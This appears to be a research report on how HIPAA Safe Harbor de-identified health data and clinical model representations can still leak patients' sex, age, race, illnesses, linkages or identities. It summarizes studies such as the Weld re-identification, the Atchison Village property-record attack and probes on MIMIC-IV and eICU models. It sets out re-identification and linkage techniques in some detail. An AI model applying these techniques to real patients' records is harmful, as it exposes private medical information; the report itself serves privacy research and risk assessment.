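# Re-identification and attribute inference from clinical machine-learning models trained on HIPAA Safe Harbor data

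## What the Safe Harbor rule removes and what it leaves

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of medical records. Under HIPAA, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote a Privacy Rule that limits what hospitals, health insurers and their contractors may do with information that identifies a patient. The rule does not restrict how a hospital uses or discloses records that it has de-identified by one of two approved methods. The simpler method, Safe Harbor, consists mainly of deleting 18 kinds of identifier listed in the rule.

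Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of its intensive-care patients will get worse. It takes ten years of records, deletes the names and record numbers, reduces every date to the year, and trains a machine-learning model on the remaining heart rates, laboratory results and nursing notes. It then gives a company the records, the trained model, or the numbers the model computes for each patient. The company cannot read a name in any of these, but it might still work out that one patient is a woman with diabetes, or that two of the records belong to the same man. It might also find out who that man is, or learn that the hospital used a particular person's record in training. These are separate risks, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

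### The eighteen identifiers

The list covers identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The items are grouped below for convenience, but their content follows *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation, as of July 2026.

| Group | What the hospital must remove |
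|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Names; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Personal reference numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan beneficiary, account, and certificate or license numbers |
| Vehicles and devices | Vehicle identifiers and serial numbers, including license plates; device identifiers and serial numbers |
| Online traces | Web addresses; IP addresses |
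| The body | Biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints; full-face photographs and comparable images |
| Place | Every geographic unit smaller than a state, except some three-digit ZIP codes |
| Time | Every element of a date except the year; ages over 89 |
| Anything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

The rules for place and time are the most detailed. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a five-digit US ZIP code if all the ZIP codes that begin with them together contain more than 20,000 people, according to current Census data. Otherwise it must replace them with 000. Using 2000 census data, HHS counted seventeen three-digit areas with 20,000 people or fewer.

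Only the year may stay in dates directly related to a patient, such as the dates of birth, admission, discharge, death and blood tests. Ages up to 89 may stay too, but older ages must be grouped into a single category of 90 or over, as must any year that would reveal such an age. If a patient was born in 1910 and came to hospital in 2010, the hospital has to report the year of birth as "on or before 1920". When HHS published the final rule in the Federal Register (2000), it explained that a hospital may give a baby's age in months, days or hours.

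Parts of an identifier count as identifiers, so initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number must be removed. The final item on the list is a catch-all that includes any "unique identifying characteristic", and HHS gives the example of the occupation "current President of State University".

Safe Harbor does not require hospitals to remove sex, race, age in years up to 89, year of treatment, state, diagnoses, drugs, procedures, vital signs or laboratory values. Some of these are quasi-identifiers, facts that do not identify anyone on their own but help to single a person out in combination. Hospitals may also keep the free text of doctors' notes, provided they delete any listed identifier that is recognizable as one. In one of HHS's examples, a hospital may leave "Newark, NJ" in a patient's intake notes, where the words stand alone and could refer to either the patient's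 address or the place of a recent car accident. The names of the treating doctors may also stay.

If a Safe Harbor table has a column for sex, a model that predicts sex from the blood tests in the same table discloses nothing new, however accurate it is, because anyone with the table can already look it up. The prediction becomes a disclosure when the recipient lacks that column, either because the hospital removed more than the rule requires or because it shared only a model's numerical summary of each patient. Even then, the hospital has not broken the rule, which doesn't require it to hide patients' sex. The rule does require the hospital to delete neighborhoods and exact admission dates, so a model that recovers either one reveals information that the hospital had to remove.

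To meet Safe Harbor, the hospital must delete the listed identifiers and also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify a patient, alone or combined with other information. HHS reads "actual knowledge" narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge.

The second approved method, expert determination, has no fixed list of identifiers to remove. A person with suitable statistical knowledge determines that the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone is "very small", and documents the analysis. An expert may keep a birth date or a full ZIP code if the rest of the data is sparse enough. The determination does not need an expiry date, but HHS notes that some experts set one because computing power and the availability of outside data change.

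A limited data set is still legally protected health information, though people sometimes confuse it with data de-identified by either method. It omits names, street addresses and most other direct identifiers but may keep exact dates, towns and full ZIP codes. A hospital may release one only for research, public health or health care operations, and only to a recipient who signs an agreement not to identify or contact the patients.

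### Where the list came from

HHS proposed the Privacy Rule in November 1999, received more than 52,000 public comments, and issued the final version on December 28, 2000. Many commenters thought the proposed list of nineteen identifiers was far too strict, arguing that a ZIP code or a birth date does not identify anybody and that researchers needed them. HHS replied in the Federal Register that a study by Latanya Sweeney, then at MIT, had convinced it otherwise. (Sweeney is best known for identifying the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts.) Other commenters argued that no record about an individual can ever be truly de-identified. HHS agreed that the probability of identification can never be exactly zero, but it interpreted the statute as requiring a reasonable balance between risk and usefulness.

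HHS compromised on the final list by letting the year of birth and the larger three-digit ZIP areas back in and narrowing a ban on photographs to full-face ones. It also replaced a test of whether the hospital had "reason to know" that patients were identifiable with the easier test of whether it actually knew. It kept two de-identification methods because hospitals and clinics differ in statistical skill. HHS thought that requiring a sophisticated analysis before every release would have burdened the less expert ones for a small gain in privacy.

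The figure of 20,000 people came from work at the Census Bureau. Researchers there studied how the share of unique records falls as an area's population grows. A record is unique if nobody else in the area matches it on a chosen set of demographic variables. The share fell quickly at first and then levelled off, at about 20,000 people with six variables, about 50,000 with ten and about 80,000 with fifteen. The Bureau would not release data on areas of fewer than 100,000 people. HHS chose the lowest of these figures because it expected a Safe Harbor table to retain few demographic variables. It estimated in the Federal Register that about 4% of records would still be unique in a three-digit ZIP area of average size, on six variables that included age, race, sex and home ownership. It thought the real risk of re-identification was much lower, because few public databases with names held comparable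 facts and few people would make the effort.

The first part of this reasoning fits intensive-care records poorly. They have few demographic variables but may have thousands of measurements, which the Census work did not consider. The second part fits better. A patient's sequence of potassium levels may well be unique in the country, but nobody publishes potassium levels next to names. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) makes the same point, noting that laboratory values can distinguish people very well but change from one test to the next and rarely appear with an identity outside health care. The guidance leaves open whether a model can find something stable underneath the changing values.

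HHS also considered setting a maximum risk, such as a probability of identification below 0.01, but decided against it. Federal statisticians had tried to define a computable measure of disclosure risk and concluded that they needed more research, so HHS called it "premature to assign mathematical precision to the 'art' of de-identification". Its later guidance adds that no single number fits every release, because the same table may be safe with one recipient and unsafe with another who has better outside data. HHS concedes that the risk remaining after either method, though very small, "is not zero".

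Some commenters had complained that identifiers lie buried in long text fields. HHS replied in 2000 that free text has "little or no value in a de-identified information set" and that hospitals would remove it anyway. Contrary to that forecast, clinical notes have since become a standard material for training language models, and one of the most widely used research databases includes them.

### MIMIC-IV and eICU

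Much of the research on privacy in intensive-care data uses two public databases. The first is MIMIC-IV, which the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built from the hospital's records. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 73,181 intensive-care stays by 50,920 patients between 2008 and 2019, within a larger set of 180,733 hospital patients. Later versions run to 2022, according to *Association of Albumin–Bilirubin (ALBI) Grade With 28-Day All-Cause Mortality* (Chen and colleagues), a study that uses the database.

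Johnson and colleagues set out to remove all eighteen identifiers. They gave each patient and hospital stay a random number and shifted each patient's dates by a patient-specific offset, so a stay can appear to take place in 2150. The true time is available only as a three-year window, such as 2011–2013, which is less precise than Safe Harbor requires. Because all of a patient's dates shift by the same amount, the time between any two events is unchanged. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* describes the older database, which also kept the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season, and hid the ages of patients over 89 by listing them as more than 300 years old.

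Johnson and colleagues ran two programs on the notes to find identifying text, and put three underscores in place of anything either program flagged. They also cut two sections from every discharge summary, the social history and the discharge instructions, because these posed a higher risk of re-identification and contained little medical content. Sex and age stayed in the tables, and race stayed in broad groups.

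The second database, eICU, is broader but less detailed than the first. Its data come from a Philips Healthcare service through which remote staff monitor intensive-care units. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, report 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They assigned random patient numbers and kept no key linking them to the originals. Times appear as offsets, and ages over 89 form one group. An outside firm, Privacert, certified that the re-identification risk met Safe Harbor standards. The team removed free-text notes and kept only entries that staff had picked from menus. The database still includes sex, ethnicity, height, weight and the hospital's region, but not its state. It also keeps the measurements, and patients with any automatically recorded heart rate have 759 readings on average, each the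 median over five minutes.

To use either database, researchers must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to try to identify anybody, although Safe Harbor itself requires no such agreement. The agreement has shaped the evidence, because it lets researchers test whether a model infers a patient's race but forbids them from trying to find out the patient's name.

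### Representations, probes and AUC

The hospital's model can illustrate the basic design that most of the experiments share. It converts two days of heart rates and laboratory results into a list of, say, 128 numbers, called a representation or embedding, and uses that list to compute the chance that the patient will get worse. The patient's sex is not an input, but the list may still contain information about it, because men and women differ on average in several blood values.

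To find out, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict sex from the 128 numbers alone, using patients whose sex is on record, and then tests it on patients it has not seen. If the probe gives three women scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for "female", and two men scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the woman has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a woman and a man. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which here is five sixths, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

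A high AUC can mislead when the attribute is rare. If 100 of 10,000 patients have an illness, a probe that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else, which corresponds to an AUC in the high 0.8s, will flag 80 patients who have the illness and 1,980 who do not. About 25 of every 26 flags would be wrong. A low AUC can also mislead, because a simple probe may miss what a more powerful one would find.

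### Four risks and what each requires

The probe measures attribute inference, the prediction of a withheld fact about a person. The fact is often a static attribute, one that does not change during a hospital stay, such as sex, age, race or a chronic illness. The attacker needs the person's stripped record or its representation, plus training data from similar patients for whom the fact is known. An attacker who uses representations must also be able to run the same model on those patients, or obtain their representations together with the known facts. The attack does not require or reveal any names.

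Linkage means establishing that two records belong to the same person, whether or not that person is identified. The attacker needs two datasets with some people in common and a way to measure how similar two records are. For example, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap in the years 2008 to 2012. Johnson and colleagues generated new patient numbers for MIMIC-IV, so nobody can join the two databases by number. Someone who matched a patient across them by a series of identical laboratory results would have linked the records without learning whose they were. Linkage can do harm even without a name, because each record may contain facts that the other lacks.

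Re-identification attaches a real identity to a record, and it requires the most of an attacker. According to HHS, it depends on a distinctive record, a second source that contains names (such as a voter register), and some means of relating the two, usually facts that appear in both. The other two risks can help an attacker meet the last condition, since attribute inference may restore a quasi-identifier that the hospital had deleted, and linkage may add the facts from a second record. But an attacker without a source of names cannot re-identify the record, however good the model is.

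In membership inference, the attacker already knows who the person is, typically has that person's record or something close to it, and wants to know whether the record was part of a model's training data. The attacker needs a copy of the model or the ability to query it, and some idea of how it behaves on records it was not trained on, because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. A positive answer may reveal little if the model was trained on everyone who passed through a large hospital, but it amounts to a diagnosis if the model was trained on the patients of an HIV clinic. According to an April 2024 guideline on the MIMIC database's access page, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues' *MIMIC-IV* (2020), users should treat any model derived from the data as containing sensitive information and share it only under the agreement that covers the records.

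## How records without names are matched to people

Attackers usually put names to health records through a linkage attack, which matches a file without names to a list with names using facts that appear in both. El Emam, Jabbouri and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information*, say such a list might come from a government office, a professional body, a data broker, people's own web pages, a stolen computer, or the attacker's acquaintances. They tried and failed to build one for the whole population of Ontario, which they attribute partly to Canadian privacy law. They succeeded for the province's doctors and lawyers, whose professional bodies publish membership lists.

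### From a record to a name

Suppose a hospital releases the record of a woman with a broken hip, and the record also gives her year of birth and three-digit ZIP area. The attacker first picks out the quasi-identifiers, here sex, birth year and area, because a voter register may have them too. The attacker then pulls from the register every woman with that birth year in that area. If 4,000 women match, the attacker has learned almost nothing. If only one does, she is a strong candidate, although a woman who never registered to vote might fit just as well. When several people match and nothing else separates them, the attacker has to guess. The chance that the guess is right is:

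chance of success = probability that all the attributes used are right × average of 1/K

K is the number of people in the population who match the record, including the patient. If every attribute is correct, an attacker who picks one of these people at random finds the patient with probability 1/K. If any attribute is wrong, the patient falls outside the group and the attacker cannot pick her. People missing from the register still count toward K, because the record may be theirs.

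The attacker's success rate is the average of 1/K across patients, which can be much higher than 1 divided by the average K. If half the patients in a file are unique and the other half are in groups of nine, the average patient is in a group of five, but the attacker succeeds 56% of the time, not 20%. A file with a large average group size can therefore still expose patients with rare combinations of characteristics.

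The formula also shows a weakness of attacks that begin with a model's predictions. If a model infers ten attributes, each with a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Each extra attribute shrinks the group of matching patients but makes it more likely that the true patient is excluded. *PrivMeSA* (2026) includes a test of this kind. A language model reads messages about an emergency patient and extracts demographics, vital signs, the complaint and the number of earlier visits. A program then counts how many of the 205,504 patients in MIMIC-IV's emergency department data match. The test treats a count of ten or fewer as a re-identification risk, following the federal Medicare agency's policy of suppressing counts below 11. The program allows small differences in the numbers, but one badly misread vital sign removes the patient's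 own record from the group. The test doesn't identify anyone by name, because the database has no names. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a similar simulated attack, which produces a shortlist that contains the true patient at a chosen level of confidence.

### Governor Weld

In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission gave researchers hospital data on about 135,000 people, mostly state employees and their families. It had deleted names and addresses but left full birth dates, sex and five-digit ZIP codes. William Weld, the governor, assured the public that the commission had protected patients' privacy. Latanya Sweeney then bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. Six people on the list shared his birth date. Three were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code. She used his birth date, sex and ZIP code to find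 his hospital record and sent it to his office.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, explained why such groups are so small. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, but the Cambridge list had only 54,805 voters. She estimated that sex, ZIP code and birth date probably made 87% of the US population unique, or 216 million of 248 million people. According to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, the share falls to 53% if the ZIP code is replaced with the town, and to 18% if it is replaced with the county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation with 2000 census data and got 63% for the original three facts.

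Sweeney later tried the method on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of DNA and health data. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that about 579 of them had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code, and that she matched 241 of those profiles to names. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. Safe Harbor would have removed the full birth date and full ZIP code from these profiles, as it would from Weld's record.

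The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones, the best-known critic of the Weld story, points out in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012) that the voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents. An unregistered man with the same birth date and ZIP code could have been the patient. He used census counts of men Weld's age in the ZIP code to estimate a 62% to 66% chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday. He attributes the re-identification mainly to Weld's fame. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, local television had shown it repeatedly, and newspapers had named the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone with the file could have found that stay without a voter list. An attacker could also be sure that a file of state employees included the governor, but could rarely be that sure about a random target.

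Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, reached a similar figure by a different method. They calculated a 58% chance that Weld was unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney's match was correct. The chance of a correct match is higher because a match can be right even when the person is not unique. A 58% chance of uniqueness implies roughly a 32% chance that one other person had the same details and a 10% chance that two or more did. A guess between two people is right half the time, and a guess among three is right a third of the time. Adding the chances of these correct guesses to the 58% gives 77%.

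The two sides disagree less about Weld than their conclusions suggest, and both probably understate how likely the match was to be correct. Their calculations count every man in the ZIP code as a possible match, but the voter list had already shown that no other registered man there shared Weld's birth date. About 35% of Cambridge's adults were not on the list. If the same was true of the 174 men Weld's age in the ZIP code, about 60 remained, and the chance that none of them shared his birthday was about 85%. This falls short of proof, and Barth-Jones is right that news reports supplied the remaining evidence.

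Barth-Jones also repeats the attack under Safe Harbor. With only a birth year and the ZIP prefix 021, Weld would be one of about 7,300 men in an area of 1.25 million people. But this version uses only the voter list and leaves out the news coverage, which Barth-Jones himself says is how Weld was identified.

### Estimating uniqueness from an incomplete sample

Barth-Jones objects more broadly that no attacker has a perfect population register, a complete and accurate list of everyone who might match. Without one, the attacker cannot rule out that someone else matches the same record. Rocher and colleagues answer that the attacker does not need to rule this out, because a small sample of the population is enough to estimate how likely another match is.

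Their method first estimates how common each value of each attribute is in the sample, such as each birth year or marital status. It then measures how strongly each pair of attributes goes together. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical tool for joining separate distributions through their correlations, combines the two into a probability for any full set of attributes, even one that never occurs in the sample. If p is the probability that a random person has a given combination and n is the size of the population, then:

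chance that the person is unique = (1 − p)^(n − 1)

For example, a combination that one person in ten million has, in a state of seven million people, is unique about half the time.

To test the method, Rocher and colleagues used census and survey data to build 210 populations in which they could count the unique people directly. With a 1% sample, their estimate of the share of unique people was off by about four percentage points on average. Of the people the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about one in fifteen was not. They found that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. If Weld's record had included his number of children (five), Sweeney's match would have been 99.8% likely to be correct.

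These results weaken the argument that an incomplete file protects everyone in it, because an attacker can tell which matches are probably right. They are weaker evidence about Safe Harbor files, because the Weld calculation uses a full birth date and a five-digit ZIP code, and MIMIC-IV and eICU have only a few demographic facts per patient. The model also treats every attribute as correct, which sets the first part of the success formula to 1.

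### Safe Harbor data and property records

In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tried to re-identify people in data that met the stricter standard. They used a 2006 study of indoor pollution in 50 homes in three California communities. Its records, which were not medical, included each resident's sex, race, education and birth year, and details of the house. Half of the team removed the identifiers listed in Safe Harbor and kept the true names secret. The other half received the stripped file and tried to name the residents, using any data they could buy or find.

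The file contained no ZIP codes, so the attackers first worked out which community each record came from. Published articles about the study named the communities and gave summary tables for them. The attackers used the residents' demographics and the level of one pollutant in the outdoor air to separate, without error, the ten homes in rural Bolinas from the forty in the city of Richmond. They then used home ownership to pick out 32 records from Atchison Village, a housing cooperative in Richmond.

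The researchers bought the county's tax register for $35, which listed the rooms and floor area of all 450 homes in Atchison Village. They used a data broker's website to find 1,290 people who had lived at those addresses, often with their birth years, and guessed each person's sex and ethnicity from their name. They then matched each record to houses, and to residents of those houses.

When the file gave exact birth years, which Safe Harbor permits, the attackers matched 11 of the 32 Atchison Village records to a single person. Eight of those matches were correct, so they had named a quarter of the participants there. For 15 of the 32 records, they had a group of fewer than five people that included the right one. When the file gave birth years only in bands of 10 or 20 years, they correctly named one person. They got no reliable matches in the other two communities. The rental homes in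 Liberty Village were too alike and their tenants moved too often, and the housing data for Bolinas dated from years after the study, when some homes might have changed.

This is the clearest demonstration that people can be named from Safe Harbor data, because the other half of the team checked the answers. However, the test was small, and its conditions favored the attacker. The three communities had about 3,000 adults in total, far fewer than the 20,000 people that Safe Harbor requires in a three-digit ZIP area. The attack also depended on a public register of bedrooms and floor areas. Sweeney and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that prescription records and marketing lists of people with particular diseases could serve the same purpose for medical data.

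### Patients in the news

Newspaper stories can link medical records to people more directly. In an earlier study, Sweeney bought Washington State's hospital data for $50 and looked for 81 patients whom local papers had named in reports of accidents and other incidents. She matched 35 of them to one record each, and a reporter confirmed the matches with patients. But the file included residential ZIP codes and ages in months, so it fell well short of the Safe Harbor standard.

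Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, repeated the exercise in Maine and Vermont, first with the files as the states released them and then with versions cut down to imitate Safe Harbor. They started with each patient's name and usually an age, a home town, a hospital and a description of the injury. In the cut-down files, 8 of 244 people in Maine (3%) and 5 of 47 in Vermont (11%) each matched exactly one record. Yoo and colleagues did not contact the patients, so nobody knows how many matches were correct. The cut-down Maine file also kept codes for seven towns of more than 20,000 people, which Safe Harbor does not allow.

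An attacker who matches a record this way already knows about the accident but learns everything else in the record. The study matched a college student who was hit by a car to a record that also listed depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. A neighbor or employer often knows as much about a hospital visit as a newspaper reports.

### Matching activity records

A patient's measurements might also link a nameless record to a person. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) imagined an employer that has named activity data from a wellness program and then receives a health provider's records, which have no names but include activity data from the same people. To simulate this, they used data from 14,451 participants in two rounds of a national health survey who had worn motion sensors on their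 hips for a week.

The attacker trained a model on each person's record number, six demographic facts (age, sex, education, income, race and country of birth) and activity from Monday to Wednesday, summed over 20-minute intervals. The model then predicted the record number from the same six facts and the activity from Thursday and Friday. The table shows the share of people it matched correctly in the 2003–2004 round. The 2005–2006 results were within about two percentage points of these.

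| What the attacker used | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Six demographic facts only | 81% | 62% |
| Activity only | 6% | 11% |
| Both | 95% | 87% |

The matching relied mostly on demographics. The share of adults matched correctly fell to 32% with only activity, age and sex, without the other four facts, and to 6% with activity alone. That 6% is still nearly 300 times what guessing among 4,720 adults would achieve, so people's movements have a pattern that carries over from one day to the next. When several people shared the same demographics, that pattern was often enough to tell them apart.

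Na and colleagues call this re-identification, but this report calls it linkage because they matched record numbers without naming anyone. An employer with a named list could add the names, but only if it held the same six facts, recorded in the same way, and activity data from the same people. The group of candidates would also have to be small. Among millions of people, far more would share each set of demographics, and the weak signal from activity data would distinguish fewer of them. Matching medical scans by anatomy relies on a stronger signal.

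### How often attacks have succeeded

El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) screened about 1,500 articles for *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* and found 14 attacks that had re-identified people, six of them involving health data. On average the attackers re-identified 26% of the records, or 34% in the health studies, but many of the files were small, and the confidence interval for health data ran from 0 to 74%. Most of the files also had little protection. Only two of the 14 attacks were on data de-identified to a recognized standard, and only one of those involved health data.

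Barth-Jones describes a re-identification test that HHS commissioned. A team of statisticians compared about 15,000 Safe Harbor records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system with a commercial database of named people. The hospital system checked the suspected matches and confirmed two, or 0.013% of the records. Even under the most generous assumptions about what an attacker might know, the team put the risk of re-identification below 0.22%.

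El Emam and colleagues do not conclude from their review that de-identification works. One test is little evidence, and unpublished attacks could raise or lower the average. Researchers may not publish failed attacks, and malicious attackers have good reason to hide successful ones. The review's search also ended in October 2010. Rocher and colleagues mention a later case, an Australian government release of medical records covering 10% of the population, which researchers re-identified within six weeks in 2016. HIPAA did not cover that release, so it does not test Safe Harbor.

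The gap between 0.013% in the HHS test and 25% in Atchison Village arose largely because the HHS team could match only on demographics, while Sweeney's team also had information about the houses. The rate also depends on the denominator. Yoo and colleagues' eight matches in Maine were 3% of the people they looked for but less than 0.01% of the file's 105,808 hospital stays. The risk to a random patient in a Safe Harbor file can be tiny even when the risk to someone whose accident was in the newspaper is hundreds of times higher.

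## Predicting sex, age, race and illness from intensive-care time series

An attacker who matches records to a voter register or a newspaper story usually needs the patient's sex, age or race in the file. A hospital can withhold those facts and the diagnoses, and release only hourly heart rates, blood pressures and laboratory results, or only the numbers that a model computes from them. How much this protects patients depends on how well a model can infer the withheld facts from the released data.

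Liao and Voldman (2023), in *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*, tested this on both large public intensive-care databases. They first measured how much sensitive attributes leak without STEER, their method for separating those attributes from the rest of a representation.

### Models that never saw the attributes

Liao and Voldman trained models on two common tasks using 38,766 adult intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, each between one and ten days long. In the first task, a model uses 48 hours of measurements to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The researchers left a six-hour gap between the end of the data and the outcome so that the model could not rely on signs that appear just before death. In the second, a model predicts the patient's SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score 24 hours ahead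 and updates the prediction every hour. The score rates the severity of organ failure from 0 to 24. They trained the SOFA models once on all the stays and once on the roughly 18,300 stays with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

They used three kinds of neural network for each. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the series one hour at a time and updates a running memory. A temporal convolutional network slides filters along the series without using later hours. A transformer weighs the hours against one another. This gave nine models, none of which received the patient's sex, age, race or chronic illnesses. The models performed about as well as earlier ones, with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89 for predicting death and a typical error of 1.5 to 1.7 points on the SOFA score.

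Liao and Voldman then trained small two-layer probes on the output of each model's hidden layers to predict 18 static attributes (sex, age, race and 15 chronic illnesses). As a control, they trained another model to predict the same attributes directly from the raw measurements. Finally, they ran 126,448 stays from eICU through the MIMIC-IV models and probes without adjusting either. The table gives AUCs for seven of the attributes, using the transformer that predicted death. That transformer leaked more about sex, age and race than any of the other eight models.

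| Attribute | Raw series, MIMIC-IV | Hidden layer, MIMIC-IV | Hidden layer, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.851 | 0.729 |
| Age (67 or over) | 0.876 | 0.869 | 0.786 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.833 | 0.810 | 0.767 |
| Congestive heart failure | 0.833 | 0.822 | 0.764 |
| Diabetes without complications | 0.831 | 0.814 | 0.870 |
| Kidney disease | 0.923 | 0.908 | 0.830 |
| Severe liver disease | 0.946 | 0.941 | 0.884 |

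The hidden layer kept nearly all the information that the control model could extract from the raw series. The task and the type of network made little difference. Across all nine models, the AUC for sex ranged from 0.823 to 0.851, and the lowest AUC for any of these seven attributes was 0.765.

On eICU, the AUCs of the nine models ranged from 0.654 to 0.894. Compared with MIMIC-IV, the AUC for predicting sex fell most, from 0.826 to 0.654 with one of the sepsis models, while the probes for diabetes generally did better. When Liao and Voldman trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV, the AUCs ranged from 0.692 to 0.884.

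The eICU test matters most for judging a real attack because it shows that the data needed to train a probe can come from another hospital. An attacker could train a probe on MIMIC-IV and use it against a hospital that withholds its patients' attributes, with a moderate loss of accuracy. The test also makes it unlikely that the probes succeeded mainly by recognizing people who had several stays in MIMIC-IV.

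### Why the attributes leak

Liao and Voldman did not investigate which measurements made the attributes predictable, but ordinary physiology, chronic illness and testing habits are all likely to contribute. Men have more muscle on average, so their blood contains more creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove. They also have more hemoglobin on average. Kidney function declines with age. Diabetes raises blood sugar and liver disease raises bilirubin, and because most chronic illnesses become more common with age, signs of illness are also signs of age. Staff order the tests they think a patient needs, so the presence or timing of a test can also reveal information about the patient.

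Training a model to predict death optimizes only the quality of its predictions, with no penalty for keeping any of this information when the task does not need it. High creatinine is a sign of failing kidneys, which makes death more likely, so the model retains the creatinine level, including the part that reflects the patient's sex. The transformer's hidden layer also has plenty of room for this information, since it holds 256 numbers for every hour of the stay.

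There is a limit to what a representation can leak. Write A for the attribute, X for the patient's measurements and Z for the representation that the model computes from X alone. Then:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality holds because anyone who has the measurements and the model can compute the representation, so a large enough model could find in X anything that a probe can find in Z. The hospital's representation therefore gives no additional information about a patient's sex to an attacker who already has that patient's measurements. The leak matters when a hospital withholds the measurements but shares the representations, assuming they are harmless.

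The inequality applies to the information present, not to how much of it a particular probe can extract. A weak probe may do better on a representation than on raw measurements because the model has already done some of the processing. In Liao and Voldman's results, predictions from the raw series were generally more accurate, as they should be with a capable control model.

### Race from four vital signs

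Sex and age have obvious effects on the body, but race is a social category, and it is less clear why heart rates and blood tests should reveal it. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Bias in vital signs?*, using only four vital signs from eICU: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Vital signs also vary with age and illness, so a model could appear to detect race when it was detecting one of those instead. To reduce this problem, they paired 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age, sex, admission diagnosis and severity of illness.

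Velichkovska and colleagues' best model, which combines many small decision trees, distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.74. The AUC rose to 0.78 in a smaller set of 1,064 patients whose ages matched exactly. It was 0.67 for distinguishing Hispanic from White patients and 0.74 for Hispanic from Black patients, though these two figures are less certain because the groups were small. The researchers then repeated the test for Black and White patients with different parts of the data.

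| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| All four vital signs | 0.74 |
| Oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, with heart and breathing rates | 0.72 |
| Oxygen saturation from arterial blood, with heart and breathing rates | 0.60 |
| Blood pressure from an arm cuff, with heart and breathing rates | 0.64 |
| Blood pressure from an arterial line, with heart and breathing rates | 0.63 |
| Values measured inside the body only | 0.64 |
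| How often staff took each measurement, without the values | 0.57 |

Much of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin color affects the reading. In the matched patients, the median oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, while the medians from arterial blood were almost the same, at 97.6% and 97.4%. A model that learns race from oximeter readings is therefore partly learning the instrument's error. According to *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values*, the oximeter shows a saturation of 88% or more in about 5% of intensive-care patients when the level in arterial blood is at or below 88%, and this happens more often in Black patients.

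Values measured inside the body still gave an AUC of 0.64, so the oximeter does not fully explain the result. Velichkovska and colleagues suggest that the severity score may be less accurate for some groups, so that patients with the same score are not equally ill, or that doctors' decisions about who gets an arterial line may differ between groups. The model may also have relied partly on differences between hospitals in equipment, routines and patient populations. The researchers did not match patients on hospital, so a model that learned the patterns of a hospital with many Black patients would have been somewhat able to predict race.

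That last explanation cannot apply to Liao and Voldman's MIMIC-IV results, because all those patients came from a single hospital. Their models also used more than four vital signs, which may be why they reached 0.81 and above. Nobody has yet fully explained where the signal comes from. In research on scans, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* similarly reports that neither the mix of diseases nor patients' build could explain how well models predicted race.

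### What the STEER measurements leave open

Liao and Voldman reduced race and age to two categories each. For race, these were Black and White. They left out the 9,111 stays, almost a quarter of the total, of patients recorded as Hispanic, Asian, American Indian, other or unknown, because each named group was too small. For age, the categories were under 67 and 67 or over, split at the median, so a correct prediction does not distinguish a patient of 68 from one of 88. Liao and Voldman call the two-way split an over-simplification.

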